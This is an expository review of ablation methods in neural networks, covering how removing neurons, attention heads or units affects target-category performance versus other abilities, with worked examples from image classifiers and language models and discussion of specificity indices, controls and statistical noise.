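# Specificity and impact when ablating neurons and other model components

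## What ablation is, and what impact and specificity mean

Ablation means switching off one part of a trained neural network and observing how the network's behaviour changes. The method resembles lesion studies in neuroscience, where damage to one area of a brain gives evidence about what that area does. As Millière and Buckner recount in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), early researchers disabled units at random and found that performance declined gradually as the damage grew. In targeted ablation, researchers instead choose units based on a hypothesis about their role.

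Some targeted ablations damage a model's performance on one kind of input and leave the rest intact, some damage it on nearly everything, and many change almost nothing. This section describes the parts that researchers remove, then defines the terms for these differences.

### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced the view of this running sum as a "residual stream", a shared channel through which all parts of the network exchange information.

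A layer makes two additions to the stream. If we leave out a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write them as

$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(h), \qquad h_{\text{new}} = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(h')$$

where $h$ is the stream as it enters the layer. The attention term is itself a sum over several attention heads. For each token, a head computes a set of weights over the tokens in the text and adds a weighted mixture of information from them to the stream. The MLP block (for "multi-layer perceptron") works on each token's vector separately. Roughly, heads move information between tokens, while MLP blocks transform it and often supply stored facts.

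The final vector is therefore the starting vector plus the outputs of every head and MLP block. Removal is easy to define, since it means taking one component's output out of the sum. The effects are harder to predict, because every later component then computes its output from an altered stream.

An MLP block is made up of neurons. In the original design, a neuron multiplies the values in the stream by its input weights, sums them, adds a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function. The result is the neuron's activation. Each neuron also has an output vector that is fixed after training. The block multiplies this vector by the activation and adds it to the stream, so the input determines only how much of the vector is added.

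Many recent models, Llama 3 among them, use a gated version known as SwiGLU. Without the constant terms, its output is

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = \sum_n \mathrm{SiLU}(g_n \cdot h)\,(u_n \cdot h)\; o_n$$

Here $g_n$ and $u_n$ are two lists of input weights for neuron $n$, $o_n$ is its output vector, and $\mathrm{SiLU}(x)$ is $x$ times a number between 0 and 1 that grows with $x$. The activation is now a product of two factors. Zhao, Choenni and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, switch a neuron off by setting the SiLU factor to zero, which makes the whole term zero. A researcher who wants to keep a gated neuron at its average has to hold the whole product constant, because the other factor would still vary with the input if only the SiLU factor were set to its average.

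A neuron is a fairly natural unit to remove because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. The residual stream has no such units. Barez and colleagues explain that one could rotate its coordinates without changing the computation, so a single coordinate has no special meaning.

Here, "component" means any part of a model that researchers can remove on its own. This includes neurons, heads, MLP blocks, experts (the parallel MLP blocks in some large models, of which only a few run for each token) and learned features (directions in a model's activations that a second, smaller network extracts). These units differ greatly in size. In five models of 2.6 to 4 billion parameters, Li and Subramani (2026, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*) count between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP blocks per model, and between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons.

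### Three ways to switch a component off

When a researcher removes a component, the network still needs some value in its place. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) defines total ablation as replacing the component's value with one that carries no information about the current input. Several replacements meet that condition, and the choice among them affects the result.

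Zero ablation sets a component's activation to zero. It needs no extra data and works for any component. Mean ablation replaces the activation with its average over a reference set of inputs. *Circuit Breaking* (2023) argues that the average would be the best general guess if the true value were unavailable, whereas zero can be a highly unusual value and so act as a strong signal of its own. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) similarly argues that zeroing a component irrelevant to a task can, through the shared stream, push later, relevant components outside their normal range.

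Counterfactual ablation replaces a component's activation with the one it has on a minimally different input. In one task that Li and Subramani study, a model must complete "Bilbo and Frodo spoke in Rivendell before Bilbo gave Sting to", where the answer is Frodo. The partner sentence keeps the template but swaps the two names' roles, which changes the answer. If a researcher runs the model on the original sentence but gives one head its activation from the partner sentence, that head's information about who gave and who received is wrong, while the rest of its contribution stays much the same. Strictly, this is only a partial ablation, because the replacement still depends on the input. The method also needs suitable pairs, which Li and Janson note may be difficult or impossible to construct for some tasks, especially for more general behaviours.

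Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can do harm. Deletion removes the information that the component supplied, and only this harm measures what the component contributed. "Spoofing" inserts misleading information, so that the network processes the input as if it were a different one, or in a way that never occurred in training.

To estimate how much each contributes, they searched for the constant replacement value that does the least damage and compared it with the usual choices. They tested the heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, on completing sentences like the one about Bilbo. For the median component, the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. All three delete the same information, so most of the harm from zeroing a component in this test came from spoofing.

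That result comes from one small model and one task, and comparisons between ablations seem more reliable than the absolute sizes of their effects. Li and Subramani repeated their main experiments, in which they removed whole sets of components and measured accuracy, using mean ablation instead of zero ablation. The accuracy drops under the two methods correlated at 0.97 for heads and MLP blocks, and at 0.86 or 0.80 for neurons, depending on how they chose the neurons. So a large drop under zero ablation is weak evidence of how much a component contributes, but decent evidence that it matters more than one with a small drop.

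### Why researchers ablate

One purpose of ablation is to test what a component does. Researchers can often train a simple classifier to read some property, such as the grammatical number of a noun, from a network's activations. This shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough instruments, one could decode the word from the ripples, but the pond makes no use of the word. If removing a component changes the network's output, the component had some causal part in producing it.

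The other purpose is to remove an ability. *Circuit Breaking* uses targeted ablation of connections between components to remove an unwanted behaviour from a model. A developer might also want to remove certain knowledge.

When researchers ablate a component to test what it does, damage elsewhere suggests that the component has a more general role than they supposed. When they ablate it to remove a behavior, such damage is an unwanted side effect.

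### Impact, spillover, specificity and selectivity

The target category is what the ablation is meant to affect, such as a class of images, a language, a culture, a fact or a task. Impact is how much the ablation changes performance on the target category. Spillover is how much the ablation changes performance on everything else, and specificity is how far impact exceeds spillover.

For example, Zhao and colleagues gave vision-language models, which take images as well as text, multiple-choice questions about pictures from 25 cultural groups. For each culture, they chose 1% of the MLP neurons and set them to zero. With one method of choosing neurons in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, accuracy fell by an average of 5.52 percentage points on questions about the culture the neurons were chosen for, and by 0.64 points on questions about other cultures. The impact is 5.52 points, the spillover is 0.64 points,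 and the difference of 4.88 points is a simple measure of specificity.

Their calculation is close to what Li and Subramani call the specificity gap, which is the drop on a category when researchers ablate its own components, minus the mean drop on that category when they ablate the components of other categories. Other indices exist and sometimes give different results.

Papers use "impact" in several senses. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) uses it mainly for the effect of an ablation on a network's accuracy across all classes pooled together. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) gives neurons an "impact score" before any ablation and uses it to rank them for removal. Below, "impact" always means the change in performance on the target category, and "overall effect" means the change in pooled performance.

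Selectivity is how much more a neuron activates for one category than for others. Unlike impact and specificity, researchers can measure it without removing anything. Suppose a neuron is active on a third of the tokens in questions about Bulgaria and on almost none elsewhere. It is highly selective, but only ablating it can show whether its removal changes any answers about Bulgaria. Selectivity is easy to confuse with the effects of ablation because researchers often use it to rank neurons and decide which to ablate.

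### Four possible outcomes

An ablation can have a strong or a weak effect on its target, and it can do so with or without damage elsewhere.

Both purposes usually call for a strong effect with little damage elsewhere. The result for Qwen2.5-VL-7B is one example. Another comes from reward models, which score a language model's answers so that developers can train it to give better ones. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) reports an ablation of the neurons associated with harmlessness. Accuracy on harmlessness tasks fell by 12 points on average, while accuracy on helpfulness tasks rose slightly, so spillover is not always harmful. The paper interprets the rise as evidence that the two objectives compete inside the model, with neurons that serve one holding back the other.

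If a researcher measures only the target, a strong effect with equal damage elsewhere can look as impressive as a specific one. Zhao and colleagues also tested LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B, where ablating the neurons chosen by one method lowered the score on the neurons' own culture by 4.43 points, the largest such drop of any method they tried on that model. The average drop on other cultures was 4.44 points. The neurons clearly mattered, but the result doesn't connect them with one culture more than another.

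Removing a small number of neurons at random usually has a weak effect everywhere. Zeroing a random 1% of neurons in Qwen2.5-VL-7B changed accuracy by 0.19 points. In *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection*, removing 28 random neurons, about 0.006% of the total, did almost nothing, while removing 28 that responded very differently to the target examples and to random text cut performance by 17.8%. Careful studies therefore include a matched random control, which ablates the same number and type of components, chosen at random. A weak effect does not prove that a component had no role, because later components can make up for part of what it did, which is known as self-repair.

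The worst outcome is a weak effect on the target together with damage elsewhere. Li and Subramani found something close to this when they ablated sets of attention heads and MLP blocks. For pairs of tasks, they removed the components that an automated method had marked as important for one task but not the other. For five of the six tasks, removing that task's components hurt the other tasks about as much as the intended one, or more. For three of those five, it also hurt the intended task little more than a matched random control did. The exception was addition, where the ablation removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

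### Whether one neuron holds one thing

Neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, although names like "Bulgaria neuron" and "harmlessness neuron" suggest a single function. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. Zeroing this neuron to remove knowledge of cities would also disturb the handling of dates and code.

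The leading explanation is superposition, the representation of more features than there are dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studies it in very small networks, for instance one that has to store five features in two dimensions. Two dimensions have only two separate axes, so a network that stores all five features must give them overlapping directions, which causes some interference between them. This works if the features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because overlapping features are then rarely present together. Language has many sparse features. The same paper observes that it seems rare for a neuron in a large language model to correspond to one clean feature.

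Superposition in large models is still a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons alone don't establish it, citing work in which such neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for every feature. Whatever the cause, removing a neuron that takes part in many things affects all of them to some degree. If a concept is spread over many neurons, removing one of them may barely affect it.

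### The central question

A component may have a high impact on one task only because, as Li and Subramani observe, it is critical for every task. A researcher who ablated it and tested only that task would see a large drop in performance and could wrongly conclude that the component is specialized for it. The question is whether the components that matter most for a given category are usually ones that all the other categories also depend on.

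If the components that most affect a target ability also strongly affect others, there is a trade-off between impact and specificity, and anyone who removes an ability by ablation will have to accept either a weak removal or broad damage. Otherwise, a good enough selection rule could find components with a strong effect on the target and little effect on other abilities. The results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and for the harmlessness neurons show that such components exist in at least some models. It is less clear how common they are, and whether that depends on the kind of network, the kind of category and the size of the unit removed.

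## Overall accuracy and single-class accuracy in image classifiers

Researchers first disagreed about how impact relates to specificity in 2018, in work on networks that classify images. An image classifier gives each picture one label, such as "bedroom" or "waterfall", from a fixed list. Researchers can measure its accuracy on all test images or only on those of one class. One group used overall accuracy to judge how important a network's parts were, another used single-class accuracy, and their conclusions appeared to conflict.

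Most of the networks in the dispute are convolutional. A convolutional layer slides small filters across the image, and each filter's grid of responses is called a feature map. Researchers ablate a whole feature map, which switches the filter off everywhere in the image. They use "unit" to mean either a feature map or, in a network without convolutions, a single neuron.

### Selectivity and overall damage

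By 2018 many researchers had tried to understand networks by finding units that respond to one recognizable thing. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether such units matter more than others to a network's performance. They measured selectivity with an index adapted from neuroscience:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

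Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's mean activation on the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its mean activation across all other classes. A unit with the same average activation for every class scores 0, and a unit that is active for only one class scores 1. If a unit averages 0.9 on bedrooms and 0.1 on everything else, its selectivity is 0.8. A unit with a little information about every class scores low, so a low-scoring unit can still be informative. *Feature contamination* (2024) uses a version that compares the top class with the mean over all classes and puts absolute values in the denominator to handle negative activations.

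Morcos and colleagues studied a small fully connected network for handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), an 11-layer convolutional network for small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10), and a 50-layer network for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They set one unit at a time to zero and measured how much the loss, a measure of error, rose on the test set. They chose zero over the unit's mean activation because mean ablation did more damage in the CIFAR-10 networks. Li and Janson later found the reverse in GPT-2 small, so which replacement does less damage seems to depend on the network.

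In the digit network, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095, and many highly selective units had almost no effect when removed. In the CIFAR-10 network the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Nearly all of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relation. In the ImageNet network, removing highly selective units also did no more damage than removing others.

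Morcos and colleagues concluded that class selectivity is a poor predictor of a unit's importance, and that interpreting a network through its most selective units may be misleading. They also suggested that highly selective units might harm performance. They based this partly on the finding that batch normalization, a training technique that rescales activations and often improves accuracy, lowered selectivity in their networks. This evidence is correlational, and they left the question of harm to further work.

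### One unit and 365 classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, ran similar ablations but measured accuracy for each class. They trained two convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet18, separately on ImageNet and on Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. One unit in the Places version of AlexNet responds to beds. When they removed it, overall accuracy fell from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on "youth hostel" fell by 23 percentage points and on "bedroom" by 15.

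The test set has 200 images of every class, so the overall drop is simply the mean of the class drops:

$$\Delta_{\text{overall}} = \frac{1}{365} \sum_{c=1}^{365} \Delta_c$$

Youth hostels contribute 23/365, or about 0.06 points, to the overall drop, and bedrooms contribute 15/365, or about 0.04. Together they account for roughly half of the 0.2-point total. The two classes lost 46 and 30 correct answers in a test set of 73,000 images. Even if removing a unit took one class from 100% accuracy to zero, overall accuracy would fall by only 0.27 points. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, it would fall by 0.1 points.

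Many other units behave like the bed unit. For each unit, Zhou and colleagues measured the maximum class accuracy drop, which is the largest drop that removing the unit causes on any single class. In the same layer, more than half of the units had a maximum drop above 10 points, and the largest was 50. Removing any one unit lowered overall accuracy by less than one point. The classes that lost accuracy also tended to be related to what the unit responds to. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls hurt accuracy most on "waterfall", and also hurt it on "fountain" and "hot spring".

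The largest accuracy drop across 365 classes needs a control, because some class will always come out worst, even if the ablated unit has no connection to any particular class. Zhou and colleagues therefore applied a random rotation to a layer's activations, zeroed one coordinate, and rotated back, which removes a random mixture of all the layer's units. In both AlexNet and ResNet18, ablating single units caused larger maximum drops than removing these random mixtures, so the concentration of damage on a few classes depends at least partly on the units themselves.

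They also removed several units in succession, each time choosing the one whose removal most reduced accuracy on a chosen class. On average, removing the first five units lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points and removing the first ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random units made a negligible difference. This is good evidence of impact, but it doesn't measure how much accuracy fell on the other classes.

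*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) gives some evidence about the other classes, from a 512-unit layer in another scene classifier. Removing the 20 units most important to a class reduced single-class accuracy to 53.0% on average, which is near chance. For "ski resort", the researchers also tried removing all but the 20 most important units. Accuracy on ski resorts fell by only 3.7 points, to 77.7%, while accuracy over all classes fell to 2.1%. Those 20 units were nearly sufficient for recognizing ski resorts, but some other classes may still depend on a few of them, so this test doesn't show how much removing them would affect those classes.

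### How both results hold

Zhou and colleagues confirmed and qualified the earlier finding. In the version of AlexNet trained on Places, removing a more selective unit reduced overall accuracy less, but the largest drop in accuracy for any single class was greater.

For example, suppose that removing one unit lowers accuracy on "waterfall" by 50 points and affects no other class, so overall accuracy falls by 0.14 points. Removing a second unit, which responds to a common texture, lowers accuracy by half a point on every class, and therefore by half a point overall. The second removal does more than three times as much damage overall, but the first does a hundred times as much damage to a single class. Ranking units by overall damage would place the waterfall unit low, although it combines high impact with high specificity.

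*Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) still ranks neurons by how much overall accuracy changes when each one is removed on its own, and compares that ranking with one based on the size of their weights. Ranking by overall accuracy is a reasonable way to find neurons that the whole network depends on, but it works poorly for finding neurons that matter to one class.

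The two sides still disagreed about how well selectivity predicts single-class damage. Zhou and colleagues describe the correlation between selectivity and the maximum class drop as particularly strong. Replying in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, Barrett, Morcos and Jakob Macke put the correlation at about 0.22 and call it significant but relatively weak, since some highly selective units were critical for a class and many were unimportant. A correlation of that size would account for only about 5% of the variation in that drop between units.

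In another test, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict, from a unit's selectivity for each class, which class its removal would hurt most. The classifier was right for 38% of units from networks it had not seen. Random guessing among 365 classes would be right about 0.3% of the time, so selectivity does help predict the most affected class, but the prediction was still wrong for most units.

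Training also affects how much the damage concentrates on a few classes. Zhou and colleagues trained a version of AlexNet with dropout in its last convolutional layer, which turned off a random half of the layer's units at each training step. Dropout made the maximum class drops much smaller in that layer and larger in the layer below, and overall accuracy was 2% lower. Batch normalization also reduced the maximum drops, with little change in accuracy, so a network can classify about as well when its units have less specific effects.

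### Comparing units within a layer

Selective units may appear useless partly because they are compared with units in other layers. In *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) removed growing groups of neurons from small fully connected networks. They ranked the neurons by selectivity and by mutual information, which measures how much a neuron's output reveals about the class. When they ranked all the neurons of a digit-recognition network in one list, removing those with the least information did more harm than removing random ones. Most of the low-information neurons were in the first layer, which supplies general features to the later layers.

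When Amjad and colleagues ranked the neurons within each layer separately, the result usually reversed, and removing the most selective or informative neurons reduced overall accuracy the most. This is an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a relation changes direction when groups are pooled. The paradox can't fully explain the 2018 result, because Morcos and colleagues also found a negative relation within the early layers of their CIFAR-10 network. Amjad and colleagues also found only a weak relation in networks with batch normalization, which many convolutional classifiers use.

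Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues (2020), in *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks*, removed single units from the fully connected layers near the end of AlexNet and a larger network, VGG-19. In the first of these layers, the more selective a unit was, the less its removal tended to raise the loss (the correlation was −0.43 in AlexNet and −0.32 in VGG-19). Removing some of the selective units lowered the total loss.

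Kanda and colleagues then examined the 597 AlexNet units in that layer that had above-median selectivity and whose removal lowered the loss. Removing a unit typically made performance worse on the category that activated it most and slightly better on the others. With 1,000 categories, the small gains together outweighed the drop in one. This differs from simple dilution, in which performance on the other categories doesn't change.

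The effects were tiny, with a median change in loss of less than 0.1% per unit, and the test images were the five in each category that each network handled best. When Kanda and colleagues removed many units at once and varied the mix of selective and non-selective units, the networks did best with both kinds, so it would be wrong to infer from the single-unit effects that a network is better off without its selective units.

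### Training networks with less selectivity

An ablation can show that a finished network relies on a unit, but not whether a network could have learned the same task without any unit of that kind. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, approached the question by changing the training. They added a term to the quantity that training minimizes:

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification loss} - \alpha\,\mu_{SI}$$

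The term $\mu_{SI}$ is the selectivity index of the units, averaged within each layer and then across layers. A negative $\alpha$ penalizes selectivity during training, and a positive $\alpha$ rewards it. The output layer is excluded because its units have to be selective.

Leavitt and Morcos trained ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, with 20 runs for each setting. A moderate penalty on selectivity lowered its mean from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised test accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60%. A stronger penalty lowered selectivity to 0.12 and left accuracy about the same as with no penalty. Accuracy suffered only when selectivity fell below about 0.10. A smaller network trained on CIFAR-10 lost no accuracy when selectivity fell by a factor of 2.5, and about 2% when it fell by a factor of 20. Rewarding selectivity hurt accuracy much more. Even the smallest reward reduced ResNet18's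 accuracy, and the largest cut it to about 25%.

A network could satisfy the penalty by spreading each selective response over several units, so that no single unit looks selective. To check for this, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the weighted combinations of units with the highest selectivity. These combinations also became less selective as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers. The penalty therefore seems to have removed much of the selectivity in the earlier layers, but some of the selectivity in the last two may only have moved into combinations of units.

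The experiments show that networks can reach high overall accuracy with much less class selectivity than they normally learn. Ordinary networks may still rely on their selective units. AlexNet, for example, can depend on its bed unit to recognize bedrooms even if a network trained differently could recognize them without one. The results are also limited to accuracy over all classes in convolutional classifiers.

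*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), also by Leavitt and Morcos, uses the single-class measure in its example of a strong hypothesis about selective neurons. If selectivity in single neurons is necessary, then ablating curve-selective neurons should lower accuracy on images of round objects, in proportion to how selective the neurons are. A fall in accuracy over the whole test set would be weaker evidence. The example also calls for a comparison with ablating curve-selective combinations of neurons, which would show whether the network relies more on those.

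### Selectivity early in training

Networks learn a lot of class selectivity, which is odd if they can do without most of it. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, followed ResNet-50 through 90 epochs (passes through the ImageNet training images). Selectivity rose sharply throughout the network in the first epoch. Over the next few epochs, it fell quickly in the early and middle layers, though not to zero. It stayed high in the last group of layers.

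They stopped training at various epochs and removed units either in order of selectivity or at random. In the early and middle layers, removing the most selective units did more damage in the first epochs than later, although one of the three groups of layers showed this less clearly. Random removals did about the same damage throughout, and always more than removing the selective units. In the last group of layers, however, removing selective units did more damage than random removal at every stage. These tests again measured overall accuracy, so removing a selective unit that mattered greatly to one class would have changed the result little.

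Ranadive and colleagues then applied the selectivity penalty to the early and middle layers, at a strength well above the level Leavitt and Morcos had found harmful. When the penalty was active from the start, accuracy was clearly lower throughout training. When it began after one to five epochs, the network did almost as well as one with no penalty. A weak penalty made little difference at any time, which fits the earlier finding that moderate suppression does no harm. Extra selectivity in the first epochs didn't help.

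They propose that the network is close to linear early in training, when later layers can use crude class signals from earlier ones as a shortcut. In support, they found that early and late layers represent images much more similarly in the first epochs than afterwards. They present the shortcut as speculation and don't know why its absence does lasting harm. If they are right, many selective units in the early and middle layers are left over from the start of training, which would help explain why removing them from a trained network often has so little effect.

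## How impact and specificity are measured

The 2018 dispute over image classifiers arose largely because one group pooled its results over all classes and the other did not. Researchers can avoid this problem by testing each category separately and putting the results in a table. They can then use the table to calculate several indices of specificity, which sometimes give conflicting results.

### The ablation matrix

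Suppose that researchers have chosen a set of components for each of several categories. They remove one set at a time and test the damaged network on every category. An ablation matrix has a row for each set they remove and a column for each category they test. The entry in row $s$ and column $t$ is a drop in accuracy:

$$D_{s,t} = \mathrm{acc}_t(\text{full model}) - \mathrm{acc}_t(\text{model without the set for } s)$$

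The entries on the diagonal, where $s = t$, are impacts, and the others are spillover. An invented matrix for three abilities, in percentage points, might look like this:

| Set removed | Drop on French | Drop on arithmetic | Drop on law |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 20 | 12 | 1 |
| Arithmetic | 2 | 15 | 1 |
| Law | 2 | 12 | 10 |

The French row shows how ablating the French set affects all three abilities. French drops by 20 points and the other two by an average of 6.5, which is the relevant comparison for someone who wants to remove French and keep the rest. The French column shows how each ablation affects French, which drops by 20 points when its own set is ablated and by 2 points when either of the other sets is ablated.

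The specificity gap of Li and Subramani works down a column. With $K$ categories, it is

$$\text{specificity gap}_t = D_{t,t} - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{s \neq t} D_{s,t}$$

In the invented matrix, the gap is 18 points for French, 3 for arithmetic and 9 for law. The same subtraction along the rows gives 13.5, 13.5 and 3.

The two readings differ most for arithmetic, which is fragile in this example. It loses at least 12 points whichever set the researchers remove, so the 15 points it loses without its own set are weak evidence of a special connection. This fragility also makes the law set look less specific along its row, although removing the French set harms arithmetic just as much. Reading down a column cancels differences in how fragile the abilities are, because the test stays the same, and reading along a row cancels differences in how destructive the sets are. Averaged over all categories,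 the two readings always agree (10 points here), since both subtract the mean of the off-diagonal entries from the mean of the diagonal.

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) measure specificity in both directions across 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, they ablated a small set of important neurons and tested the model on the other 45 tasks to see whether scores fell more within the same domain than in other domains. Ablating social neurons lowered scores by 7.9 points on other social tasks and by 2.0 points on tasks in other domains. Ablating other domains' neurons lowered scores on social tasks by 3.7 points. The drop within the social domain was therefore about four times the first cross-domain drop and about twice the second.

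The result also depends on which categories are in the matrix. Two of Li and Subramani's six tasks are the easy and hard versions of one question-answering benchmark. If the model handles both in the same way, removing either task's components will hurt performance on both, and those components will seem less specific than they would if the matrix included only one of the two tasks.

### Differences and ratios

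Specificity can also be measured as the ratio of the drop on the target to the mean drop elsewhere. Suppose that removing set X lowers the target score by 6 points and other scores by an average of 0.5, while removing set Y lowers them by 40 and 30. Y seems almost twice as specific by the difference between the drops (10 points versus 5.5), but X seems nine times as specific by their ratio (12 versus about 1.3). Neither measure alone shows that removing X leaves most of the target ability in place while removing Y badly damages the model overall.

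Ratios become unstable when the drop outside the target domain is close to zero. In the experiments of Han and colleagues, removing neurons for language tasks lowered performance by 20.4 points within the domain and 0.46 points outside it, a ratio of 44. For formal reasoning neurons, the drops were 32.0 and 3.0 points, a ratio of about 11, although the difference between the two drops was larger than for language. If removing the language neurons had lowered performance in other domains by another half a point, their ratio would have fallen by more than half. When an ablation slightly improves performance elsewhere, as sometimes happens, the ratio has no useful meaning.

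Another weakness of differences is that they tend to grow with the total damage until accuracy approaches chance. On four-option questions, a category where the model starts at 85% accuracy can lose about 60 points before reaching chance, while one that starts at 40% can lose only 15. Dividing each drop by the starting accuracy only partly corrects for this.

Han and colleagues repeated their ablations in one model, Qwen2.5-32B, using neuron sets of four different sizes. The sizes below are percentages of the neurons that their selection rule scored as helping with a task, and the drops are in percentage points.

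| Share removed | Drop within domain | Drop on other domains | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 15.0 | 1.2 | 13.8 | 12.9 |
| 0.1% | 18.3 | 2.0 | 16.3 | 9.0 |
| 1% | 29.0 | 6.2 | 22.8 | 4.7 |
| 5% | 43.0 | 16.6 | 26.4 | 2.6 |

As the sets grow, specificity rises by one index and falls by the other. The choice of index could therefore determine which of two selection rules looks more specific at a single set size. It is safer to report both raw drops, ideally as curves over the number of components removed. The curves also allow a fairer comparison of how much spillover each rule causes at the same impact.

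### Two kinds of control

Li and Subramani turn the comparison with a matched random control into an index of necessity:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\mathrm{acc}(\text{random set removed}) - \mathrm{acc}(\text{chosen set removed})}{\mathrm{acc}(\text{full model})}$$

If a model scores 80% when intact, 76% without a random set of components and 40% without the chosen set, necessity is (76 − 40)/80, or 0.45. The random set is drawn from components outside the chosen set. Matching the two sets by component type is important because an MLP block contributes far more to the model's output than a single attention head. Matching can be difficult because a model with 26 layers has only 26 MLP blocks, and a chosen set that includes most of them leaves too few for the random set.

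A random control tests whether the chosen components are important but not whether they are specific, because a component that every task needs has high necessity for each task. Li and Subramani found sets of such components, which passed the necessity test with almost no specificity gap. Detecting them requires a comparison with the components of other categories.

Neuron sets selected for other categories are also a closer comparison than random sets. The same rule selected them, so they probably resemble the chosen set in how active their neurons are and which layers they come from. For their vision-language models, Zhao and colleagues drew a single random control set from all layers, with no quota for each layer. If the chosen neurons cluster in a few layers, some of their extra effect over the random set could come from which layers they are in.

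### What to count as damage

Accuracy is the most common outcome measure, but it can stay the same even when many answers change. This happens, for example, if an ablation turns ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right. Zhao and colleagues therefore also report the flip rate, the share of questions on which the model's answer changes. The flip rate counts every change, including those from one wrong answer to another, so it can never be smaller than the change in accuracy.

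Accuracy and flip rate, the share of answers that change, can lead to quite different conclusions. Zhao and colleagues chose neurons in Qwen2.5-VL-7B based only on how often they fired for a culture. Ablating these neurons raised accuracy on that culture by only about one point on average, but it changed 17% of the answers, compared with 5% for random neurons. The flip rate on other cultures was also 17%, so these neurons affected many answers without being specific to any culture.

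A damaged model may also start giving the same answer to every question, which still yields about 50% accuracy when there are two options. Han and colleagues account for this by testing pairs of questions with opposite answers and counting a pair as correct only if the model gets both right. Random guessing scores 25% on this measure, and repeating one answer scores zero. GPT-2 scored between 3% and 9% on their reasoning domains because it mostly preferred the same continuation for both questions.

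Loss and perplexity are more sensitive, because they register changes in the model's confidence before any answer changes. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if choosing between ten equally likely tokens. Researchers can measure perplexity on any text, without writing questions. However, most tokens in ordinary text depend on grammar and common phrases, so losing a fact may barely change perplexity. Raw differences can also mislead, because a rise from 5 to 10 in one language and a rise from 20 to 40 in another are the same increase in loss, although the second looks four times as large.

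Loss and accuracy can rank two ablations in opposite orders. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama ablated randomly chosen attention neurons in four models. An attention neuron here is one of the numbers in the mixture of information that a head gathers, before the head writes to the residual stream. With 90% of these neurons set to zero, RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words, got 11.2% of its predictions right with a loss of 12.99. When the neurons were given activations from a string of random tokens instead, accuracy was worse, at 7.6%, but loss was better, at 11.32.

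Two other measures compare the ablated model with the intact one, without using the correct answers. Li and Janson measure the ablated model's loss relative to the intact model's predictions. This resembles a graded flip rate, in which a change counts as damage even if it happens to correct an error. The other measure is how far the ablation moves the hidden state, the vector in the residual stream, for instance as one minus the cosine similarity between the vectors before and after ablation. A change in a later layer's hidden state shows that the ablation affected that layer, but it is poor evidence of an effect on behaviour, because the change may lie in a direction that doesn't affect the remaining layers' output.

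### How much of a drop is noise

Tests of a single category are often small. Zhao and colleagues evaluated their ablations on 102 questions for Egypt and 203 for France, for example. Suppose that a test has 150 questions and that an ablation changes 12% of the answers, which is close to the flip rate they found when removing a culture's own neurons. Each question contributes −1, 0 or +1 to the change in the number of correct answers. The variance per question can't exceed the share of answers that change, so the standard error of the accuracy change is at most

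$$\sqrt{\frac{0.12}{150}} \approx 0.028$$

or 2.8 percentage points. It would be somewhat lower if many of the changes were from one wrong answer to another. The usual 95% margin is about twice the standard error, or 5.5 points.

Their impact of 5.52 points in Qwen2.5-VL-7B is an average over 25 cultures, so its standard error is roughly 0.6 points if the errors are independent. The same impact in one test of this size would be hard to tell from chance. Single entries of the matrix are therefore less reliable. The matrix has 600 off-diagonal entries, and about 30 would pass a 5% significance test by chance alone, so an unexpected link between two cultures could easily be a false positive.

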